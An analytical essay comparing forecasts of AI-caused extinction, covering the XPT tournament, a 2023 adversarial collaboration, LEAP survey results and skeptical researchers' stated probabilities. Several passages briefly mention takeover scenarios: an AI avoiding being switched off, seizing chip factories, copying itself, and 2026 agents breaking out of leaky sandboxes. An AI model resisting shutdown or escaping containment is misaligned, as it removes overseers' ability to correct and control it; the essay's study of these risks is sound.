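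Bostrom uses the same 40 remaining years as the example above and arrives at a threshold of 97%. He asks when launching superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people now alive, on the assumption that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to raise their remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

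$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, making 60 in total, the threshold falls to about 33%. Bostrom treats this as a deliberately simple model and leaves out future generations. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would be well below his threshold for launching, but twenty times above the 0.25% cap for ranking a ten-year systemic harm ahead of extinction.

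## What probabilities have panels of skeptical forecasters given?

To check whether a skeptic's ranking is consistent with its cap, we need probabilities that skeptics have stated. The two best collections come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT in 2022 and a smaller follow-up in 2023. The typical skeptic in these panels put the probability of AI extinction, or something close to it, by 2100 at well under 1%, though individual answers differed by factors of thousands.

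### How the XPT worked

About half of the XPT's 169 participants were superforecasters, meaning generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, and the rest were experts. (Published accounts disagree about which group had 80 members and which had 89.) In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues say the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

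The tournament had four stages. Participants made individual forecasts and refined them in teams. The teams debated the questions and wrote up the main arguments on each side. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Rewarding accurate forecasts of extinction by 2100 is difficult because the outcome would be known too late to award prizes, and no one who correctly predicted extinction would be alive to collect one. For questions that ran past 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own probability and also guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and the closest guesses earned the best scores. The organizers gave separate prizes for good written rationales.

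Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to consider which arguments will persuade other careful forecasters. But it rewards them for predicting the group's answers, and people who do that well may not be better at predicting the future. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at guessing other superforecasters' answers. The two groups were about equally good at guessing the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their lead may come more from knowing each other's views than from insight.

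Forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by a given year, with extinction defined to include a fall in the global population below 5,000. A separate question covered catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

### What the XPT participants forecast

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median superforecaster gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%, or about one in 260, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. Both groups thought catastrophe much more likely than extinction.

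| Median probability that AI causes the event | Superforecasters, by 2030 | Superforecasters, by 2050 | Superforecasters, by 2100 | AI experts, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 3% |

Forecasters within each group disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. The middle half of the superforecasters ranged from nearly zero to about 1% for extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the AI experts from 0.25% to 12%. At least a quarter of the AI experts were therefore more skeptical than the median superforecaster. Secondhand accounts can leave out even the difference between the groups. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of AI extinction as "near 3 per cent", which is the experts' median alone.

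The superforecasters' median also depends on which of them we count. It was 0.225% among the 78 who completed a survey after the tournament, and 0.088% among the fifth with the best reciprocal scores. Experts with better reciprocal scores also tended to give lower estimates of risk. If reciprocal scores track accuracy over many decades, we should give the lower figures more weight, but nobody has been able to check whether they do.

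Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. These ratios are only a rough guide to where the groups disagree, because the person with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other. The experts' median for catastrophe is between five and six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction is about eight times as high. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people at all, rather than about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

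The superforecasters' median for extinction rises from 0.03% by 2050 to 0.38% by 2100, so more than nine-tenths of the probability falls after 2050. For someone who counts only people now alive, a later extinction means a higher cap. Two such people who both answer "0.38% by 2100" may therefore have quite different caps if one expects the danger in the 2030s and the other in the 2090s.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They seem to have expected many people to survive a nuclear war, and to have seen AI as one of the few things that might leave no survivors.

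### How little the discussion changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The organizers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups closer together, and they gave participants four months to talk and rewards for sharing their best arguments.

Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This evidence concerns the worried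 participants and gives no reason to think the skeptics were free of the same habit, which would equally keep their estimates low.

Others blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had never seriously encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months spent discussing a dozen other questions as well. Peter McCluskey, who took part, thought the organizers had asked participants to persuade each other on too many questions (59). He also admitted that he arrived unprepared to explain why he considered AI underhyped, because he had half forgotten that smart people disagreed. If these complaints were right, a smaller group with more time and better advocates should have moved closer to agreement.

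### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all given AI extinction less than 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected them to give probabilities above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group.

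The work lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Skeptics read a series of essays arguing that this century could be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk. Participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the organizers turned 33 of them into quick forecasting questions.

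The main question covered existential catastrophe by 2100, which included, as well as extinction, any collapse in which the human population stayed below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It was narrower than the XPT's question in one respect. If AI reduced humanity to 4,000 people whose descendants repopulated the Earth, that would have counted as extinction under the XPT's 2022 question but not as existential catastrophe under the 2023 question.

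| Probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and nearly all of the change came from the concerned side. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said governments and the public were responding to AI more seriously than they had expected, so events outside the project had moved them more than the skeptics had. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. (One more went up because of a typing error in the first answer.)

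Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists matched fairly well. The participants had at least learned what their opponents thought, though a deeper understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

The skeptics' median of 0.12% is below the superforecasters' 0.38% from the year before, even though it covers an event that is broader in most respects. This is probably because the institute chose people who had already answered below 1%. Their median therefore isn't a measure of what superforecasters in general believe, or independent confirmation that the risk is low. It is better evidence of how firmly a group of well-informed skeptics holds its view when good opponents challenge it.

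The skeptics' forecasts varied widely. At the start, they ranged from one in a billion to 3%. By the end, they ranged from one in a million to 2%, which is still a factor of 20,000. Eleven forecasts with a mean of 0.46% add up to about 5%. The six skeptics at or below the median of 0.12% contributed at most 0.7 percentage points of that total, so the other five must have averaged at least 0.85%, far above the median used to represent the group in summaries.

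The mean may be the better summary for calculating expected loss. Someone who gave each of the 11 an equal chance of being right would have a credence equal to the mean, 0.46%. That is almost four times the median, because the few high answers raise the mean much more than the very low ones reduce it.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humans within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic gave 1%, about eight times the skeptics' figure for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant gave 32%. At face value, a 1% chance of losing at least 60% of humanity means an expected loss of at least 0.6% of humanity, five times the expected loss from a 0.12% chance of losing everyone. Anyone who ranks systemic harms above all catastrophic risks, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, has to weigh those harms against the larger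 expected loss.

### The next thousand years

The two sides came much closer together on a question about the next thousand years. It covered several severe outcomes:

- AI causes human extinction, whether intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse.
- Misaligned AI causes a 50% drop in the human population.
- Human well-being falls below 4 out of 10 because of AI misalignment, accidents or misuse.

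The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The skeptics' 30% is not a probability of extinction. Someone could give that figure because they expect serious systemic harm, with AI making people miserable for a long time but not killing them.

The 30% is also consistent with the 0.12%, because the skeptics spread their probability more evenly over the millennium than the concerned group, which put most of its probability before 2100. Spreading the 30% perfectly evenly would put only about 2.3% before 2100, for all the outcomes together. Much of the skeptics' apparent optimism is an expectation that the danger will come later. Asked when AI would dominate humans at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median skeptic 2450.

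Harm in 2450 can't affect anyone alive today, so much of the skeptics' 30% matters only to people who also care about those not yet born. Even people who do might reasonably think that later generations will be better able to deal with the problem.

### Why the skeptics' numbers are low

The skeptics expected AI to become powerful. Their median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Some said that an AI would also need strong physical capabilities to do severe harm, and that many uncommon tasks would still require people. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI systems can become very capable while people stay in charge.

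The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. For humanity to die out by 2100, they argued, many things would have to go wrong in a short time. Developers would have to build a superintelligence, it would have to turn out misaligned or malevolent, people would have to lose control of it, and it would then have to kill everyone. Suppose, as an invented example, that extinction requires five steps and each has a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The overall probability is then

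$$0.25^5 \approx 0.1\%$$

which is about where the median skeptic began. But if each step has a 50% chance, the result is 3.1%, close to the XPT experts' median. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce a thirtyfold disagreement about the total. The concerned group also had a reply in kind. They thought that survival requires many things to go right, several of which they considered unlikely, and they started from the many species, such as large mammals on most continents, that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

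One skeptic also said that "extinction or near-extinction is really hard". XPT teams had made the same point in more detail. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes that don't depend on the rest of civilization. An AI seeking resources or trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt these people down. Some XPT participants replied that an AI might use an engineered pathogen or self-replicating machines, which wouldn't need to search for anyone. I find the skeptics' argument fairly convincing as a reason to separate extinction from catastrophe. It gives much less reason to lower the estimated chance of a catastrophe that kills most people and leaves the tribes alone, and a comparison of expected losses has to include that outcome too.

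The skeptics expected society to respond, and thought AI experts underestimated how many safeguards people would build and how useful even imperfect safeguards could be. Some XPT forecasters pointed out that an AI trying to take over chip factories, mines and robot production would give the world's major militaries time to notice and fight back. Concerned participants answered that commercial and strategic incentives push developers to be incautious. Both sides agreed that society's response matters, and three of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts because they saw signs of a stronger one.

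These reasons reflected the skeptics' view that long theoretical arguments without direct evidence have a poor record in forecasting. The skeptics wanted real examples of AI doing dangerous things. Several also saw no convincing reason why an advanced AI would want to harm large numbers of people. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theory, partly because it thought past frequencies are of little use in forecasting a technology without precedent.

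One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would be the kind of evidence the skeptics wanted. For one typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

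Part of the reason is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's credence today has to equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who now says 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later say 1%, since

$$10\% \times 1\% = 0.1\%$$

even if every other possibility takes them to zero. Skeptics can be open to evidence and still expect to move very little.

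### Newer panel figures

The best panel figures for extinction still date from 2022 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. Superforecasters underestimated that progress even more than experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. We don't know what the same 11 skeptics would answer now.

The institute has collected newer forecasts of catastrophe through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. LEAP defined an AI-related catastrophe almost exactly as the XPT had, but asked for separate forecasts under different rates of AI progress.

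| Median AI expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The 2% for slow progress is almost the same as the superforecasters' unconditional estimate in 2022, and the 10% for rapid progress is close to the AI experts' 12%. Different expectations about the rate of progress may therefore explain part of the gap between the two groups. But the 2023 skeptics expected very powerful AI by 2100 about as confidently as their opponents did, so the two sides must also have disagreed about what such an AI would do.

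LEAP's experts are not a panel of skeptics, and we can't convert their answers into probabilities of extinction by using the 2022 ratio between the probability of extinction and that of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Written comments in the new survey suggest that forecasters disagree about this ratio. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before any catastrophe could kill that many people.

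The superforecasters in LEAP gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters can evidently expect AI to do serious damage and still think it very unlikely to kill everyone.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about democratic decline, one of the systemic harms on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are currently democracies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight will have become authoritarian by 2040. In the same scenario, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people between 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. The experts thus consider the systemic harm several times as likely as the catastrophe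 over a similar period. That supports ranking the systemic harm higher, but the ranking also depends on how bad losing two large democracies would be compared with those deaths.

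## What probabilities have individual skeptical researchers given?

Probabilities from individual skeptics are much scarcer than panel forecasts. Many well-known skeptics call extinction unlikely, or compare it with some other danger, without giving a number. The few who estimate its probability give figures from about 3% to practically zero.

### The figures

Gary Marcus gave the clearest number in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, a newsletter post from July 2025. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, put his p(doom) "at maybe 3% now". He gave no end date for the estimate.

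The best-defined figure comes from "15", the pseudonymous developer who founded the speech-generation site 15.ai. On 10 September 2026, 15 posted on X that the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was below 1%, arguing that humanity would always find ways to intervene. Unlike most such estimates, this one specifies both the event and the period. But "below 1%" is only an upper limit, so it is also consistent with an estimate of one in a million.

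Liam Robins, a newsletter writer who has published two long accounts of how he reached his estimate, put his P(doom) at 3.38% in mid-2025. He has since raised it to 17.42% (Robins 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*).

In December 2023, the software engineer Grady Booch equated his p(doom) with the chance that all the oxygen in his room would spontaneously move to a corner and suffocate him. He obviously meant zero. Physics does allow this to happen, but a room holds something like $10^{26}$ oxygen molecules, which would all have to be in the same corner at once, so the probability is a decimal point followed by roughly a hundred trillion trillion zeros.

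Yann LeCun's estimate is probably the most repeated of any skeptic's. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now runs AMI Labs. Lists of p(doom) values often put his below 0.01%. *List of p(doom) values*, compiled by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, explains his entry with the words "less likely than an asteroid". The remark circulates without its original context, so the table gives it as reported.

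| Probability | Who and when | What they gave | Event and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% or more | Gary Marcus, July 2025 | "maybe 3%" | p(doom), no end date |
| About 1% or more | Liam Robins, mid-2025 | 3.38%, since abandoned | Existential risk from AI |
| 0.1% to 1% | 15, September 2026 | Below 1%, so possibly in a lower row | Extinction by 2100 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | Nobody | | |
| Below 0.01% | Yann LeCun, as reported by PauseAI | "less likely than an asteroid" | Not defined |
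| "Zero" | Grady Booch, December 2023 | As likely as suffocating because the oxygen moved to a corner | p(doom) |

The gap in the middle may be partly due to how people state probabilities. The forecasters in the 2022 and 2023 panels had to enter a number, and several entered small fractions of a percent. People speaking for themselves tend to choose a round percentage or a figure of speech, and rarely say something like "one in three thousand" in an interview.

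### What LeCun's asteroid implies

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a million. A crude check gives a similar answer. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago, and one such impact in 660,000 centuries is a rate of one in 660,000 per century. If LeCun thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out over the next hundred years, then

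$$p < \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0001\%$$

Ord's estimate also covers collapses that leave survivors, so the limit for extinction alone should be lower still.

This probability is at most a hundredth of the 0.01% usually listed for LeCun. It would also put him below all 11 skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose lowest final estimate was one in a million. A stricter reading would make his probability lower still. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids more than 10 km across that come near the Earth, so Ord puts the chance of one hitting us in the next century below one in 150 million.

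LeCun probably didn't have any of these rates in mind. An asteroid strike is a stock example of a danger that nobody plans their life around, and someone who vaguely supposed its chance was one in 10,000 could make the same remark with a credence a hundred times higher than one in a million. The comparison implies one in a million only if we take it literally, so it would be a mistake to treat that figure as LeCun's considered forecast.

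He has also made a much weaker comparison. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), LeCun says that any guess is a wild one but that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The implied probability depends on what counts as a nuclear holocaust. The superforecasters in the XPT gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. If "a lot less likely" means a tenth as likely, LeCun's remark is consistent with a probability of 0.4%, which is more than three times the median of the 2023 skeptics. If he meant a nuclear war that leaves no survivors, which the superforecasters put at 0.074%, the same calculation gives about 0.007%. The two comparisons don't contradict each other, because anything less likely than an extinction-scale asteroid is also a lot less likely than nuclear war. But the nuclear comparison alone gives no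 reason to put LeCun's estimate anywhere near one in a million.

Other writers have interpreted LeCun's view as a probability of zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes him as believing the probability is "effectively zero". The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, could easily give the same impression. In the interview, LeCun says he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, but his "zero concerns" are about recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. A person can be unworried by a risk and still give it a probability above zero, as most people do with lightning.

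### Skeptics who give words instead

LeCun's "wild" guess puts him close to the skeptics who decline to give a number. The best known of these are Narayanan and Kapoor, who refuse on principle. But a researcher can consider the numbers guesses and still give one. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and is far more worried, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", and he still gives 10% to 20%.

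The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he is far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position. His post includes two percentages, but both are hypothetical and neither is his own estimate of the risk. He imagines coming to believe in a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years, and asks whether he could then look his grandson in the face without trying to prevent it. He also calculates that if mathematicians reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

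Other skeptics describe the probability in words rather than numbers. Andrew Ng, who founded the newsletter The Batch, argued in its piece *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that extinction isn't likely and that sensational claims about it are themselves harmful. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, expects AI to take people's jobs. When Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, asked him about extinction in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, Vardi said people would have to be "incredible idiots" to let the technology run amok that far. He couldn't say it was impossible, only "very unlikely". That could mean 3% or one in a million, so it doesn't do much to narrow down which row of the table his view belongs in.

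Oren Etzioni's answer to Broad and Metz was that "we are very far away". That is a claim about timing, and someone could agree with it and still expect extinction in the 2080s. According to Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh ranked five routes to disaster by plausibility. He put a slow unraveling of society through job losses, misinformation and polarization first, and ranked an engineered pandemic above an AI that turns everything into paperclips. His ranking doesn't establish how probable any of the routes is, since even the most plausible could be extremely unlikely.

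In a 2023 public debate, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, joined LeCun in opposing the motion that AI poses an existential threat. An essay on the event, *Munk AI debate*, argues that the important question is whether the chance of extinction in the next 50 years is more like "over 10%" or "one in a gazillion". Her position in the debate doesn't answer that question, because someone who put the chance at 1% could still oppose the motion by reserving the word "threat" for more likely dangers.

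Field's survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers has a similar problem. About 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but "overstate" is relative to what others claim. Somebody who keeps hearing 50% could think the risk overstated and still put it at 5%. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so if everybody answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

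### Why the figures are hard to compare

Definitions of "doom" vary. PauseAI warns that the word most often refers to AI taking over from humanity, but can also cover a pandemic that kills a large part of the population or the collapse of society after a cyberattack. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) defines it as human extinction within the 21st century. The definition matters a lot for skeptics' estimates. Many skeptics give a low number mainly because they think some people would survive almost anything, which makes extinction less likely but doesn't affect the probability of a takeover.

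Growiec and Prettner also distinguish p(doom) from the probability of extinction once transformative AI exists. They define transformative AI as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. A skeptic who sees a 20% chance of such AI this century, and a 1% chance that it would then kill everyone, has an overall probability of about 0.2%, ignoring any risk from weaker AI. That skeptic belongs in either the first or second row of the table, depending on which of these probabilities they were asked for.

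A missing date can matter just as much. A 0.05% risk over the next ten years would add up to nearly 0.4% by 2100 if the rate stayed the same. People can also get a stated date wrong when they repeat the number. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but a few lines later calls the same figure the chance of destruction by 2030. She objects that no data support such numbers, but even if they are guesses, they should be reported with the correct date.

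Figures can also change when writers repeat them. Field's paper gives the probability of doom according to Roman Yampolskiy, perhaps the most pessimistic researcher in the field, as 99%, while Axios gives it as 99.99%. He may have said both at different times. The first figure leaves humanity a 1% chance of avoiding doom and the second a 0.01% chance, a difference of a factor of 100. An error of that size in a skeptic's figure would move it two rows in the table.

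Remarks in interviews are also less considered than the XPT's forecasts, which participants refined over months and the organizers scored. Shapira asks Vardi "What's your P(Doom)?" about seven minutes into their interview. Vardi answers live, to a host who disagrees, and nobody will score the answer. It may still be sincere, but choosing between 0.1% and 0.5% takes some thought, and people talking in public have little reason to work it out. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a related point about worried people, for whom a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A skeptic's "under 1%" may likewise be shorthand for "I don't believe it".

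### Who changed their mind in 2025 and 2026

Marcus's 3% was a revision. In May 2025 he had debated Shapira, who framed their disagreement in *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* as one between about 50% and less than 1%. Marcus argued then that humans are too resourceful, genetically varied and widely spread for AI to kill them all. He considered catastrophe likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely". He worried mainly about people misusing AI, and thought society could eventually stop even someone making biological weapons at home.

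Two months later, Marcus changed his estimate because of Elon Musk. He listed what it would take to "really screw up the planet", including a person with worldwide reach, influence over governments and information, physical machines in many countries, and poor control over a widely used AI. He concluded that Musk was close to fitting this description. Musk had said at the launch of the chatbot Grok 4 on 9 July that he thought AI would probably be good for humanity, but if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. His company had failed for days to stop Grok from producing antisemitic and violent text, and Marcus saw almost no regulation that would restrain the company. Marcus still thought it very improbable that there would be a billion robots this decade, and he thought Grok was a long way from being able to plan a takeover.

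We can't tell how big this revision was. A move to 3% is roughly a tripling from just under 1%, but a 300-fold increase from one in 10,000. If his earlier estimate had been 0.1%, he should have thought there was at most about a one in 30 chance that he would ever reach 3%, and he got there within two months. Either something quite surprising happened in July 2025 or "vanishingly unlikely" had been too strong. It is also a little unclear what the 3% covers, because the post opens with literal extinction but its last sentence is about "significant harm to the world", a far wider category.

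Gowers changed his view without giving a probability. Until recently he worried more about climate change than about AI, and in a conversation recorded in January 2025 he argued mainly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now thinks that people who have studied the subject answered objections like his long ago. He started reading seriously about it after agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety.

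LeCun called the idea of AI threatening humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and the hacking incidents of 2026 didn't change his mind. He told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what their operators asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". On his account, the incidents are evidence of bad engineering, which he considers "totally preventable". The developer 15 also wrote in September 2026 that an impressive mathematical proof by an AI had left their estimate much the same.

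Robins made the largest numerical revision, from 3.38% to 17.42%, and new evidence about AI explains only a modest part of it. He had first estimated the risk from the arguments themselves, then reduced that estimate to allow for people who disagreed. In August 2026 he decided that his method for making this reduction was completely wrong and had cut his estimate by more than a factor of ten. His estimate from the arguments alone must therefore have been more than a third when he published 3.38%.

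## How much weight can a probability below one percent bear?

Comparing a skeptic's probability with the cap her priorities imply is informative only if the likely error in the probability is smaller than the gap between the two. Suppose she says 0.1% and her ranking of priorities implies a cap of 0.25%. If she would have said 1% to a slightly different question, her 0.1% can't establish that the ranking is consistent. Forecasting research gives some idea of how large such errors get, and a few are very large.

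### Asking for odds instead of percentages

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates to compare the public with the XPT's participants. When it asked for percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, members of the same sample read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

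| Median probability by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" after reading examples | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that at least one of these sets of answers must be wrong by many orders of magnitude. (His own summary mixes up the two rows by comparing the 5% with the 1 in 30 million.) He attributes the difference to anchoring, in which people who are unsure of an estimate stay close to whatever number they have just seen. Odds remind people of lotteries, while everyday percentages are mostly between 1 and 100.

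The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change affected the answers. One example was the chance that a random newborn becomes US president, which the institute gave as 1 in 10 million. Both medians were just below that, so I suspect the examples influenced the answers.

People disagree about whether superforecasters are open to the same effect. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. A reader replied that a weaker effect could still be very large, since the full effect is almost a millionfold. Asking for odds might lower the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold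 and the experts' ten-thousandfold, which would still be consistent with the employee's prediction. The XPT medians for AI extinction would then be about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for AI experts, and the disagreement between the groups would almost disappear.

The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, so the percentage format didn't keep their answers above 1%. But the public's median for 2030 was also tiny, at 0.001%, and the format still affected the public's answers for 2100. Reciprocal scoring would not have corrected an effect that everyone shared, because if percentages pushed all the answers up, the best prediction of those answers would have been higher too.

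The Forecasting Research Institute could settle this by giving superforecasters the same question in both formats. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) describes its plans to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true answer. The institute was also testing new ways of asking for tiny probabilities, and suggested trying comparative questions, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike. Morris writes that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but treat it as much bigger than it is once asked to think about it. Any format has to deal with this problem. In 2025, the institute still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work.

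### Why a good track record doesn't help much

People usually choose between two forecasters by comparing their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this fails for very unlikely events, because overestimating the probability of such an event hardly affects a forecaster's standard scores.

One standard measure is the Brier score, which *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) defines as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast again scores 0, and any other forecast scores below 0.

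Suppose one forecaster gives a rare event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and practically zero. On an ordinary question, such as who will win an election, giving the actual outcome 71% instead of 70% improves the score by 0.0059. That is enough to offset overestimating 59 such rare events by a factor of 10,000 each.

Narayanan and Kapoor turn this into a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports a probability below 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G.

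Call G's floor $\epsilon$, so $\epsilon = 0.01$. The two forecasters behave differently on only a fraction $\epsilon$ of events. On those events, F's average advantage is of the order of $\epsilon$ under the logarithmic score and $\epsilon^2$ under the Brier score. Spread over all events, it shrinks to $\epsilon^2$ and $\epsilon^3$. Luck gives each forecast's score a variance of about 0.1, so F's advantage $d$ becomes visible only after something like $1/d^2$ forecasts:

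$$N_{\text{log}} \sim \frac{1}{\epsilon^4} = 10^8 \qquad\qquad N_{\text{Brier}} \sim \frac{1}{\epsilon^6} = 10^{12}$$

Detecting a systematic overestimate of rare events from a track record would require about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect one this way.

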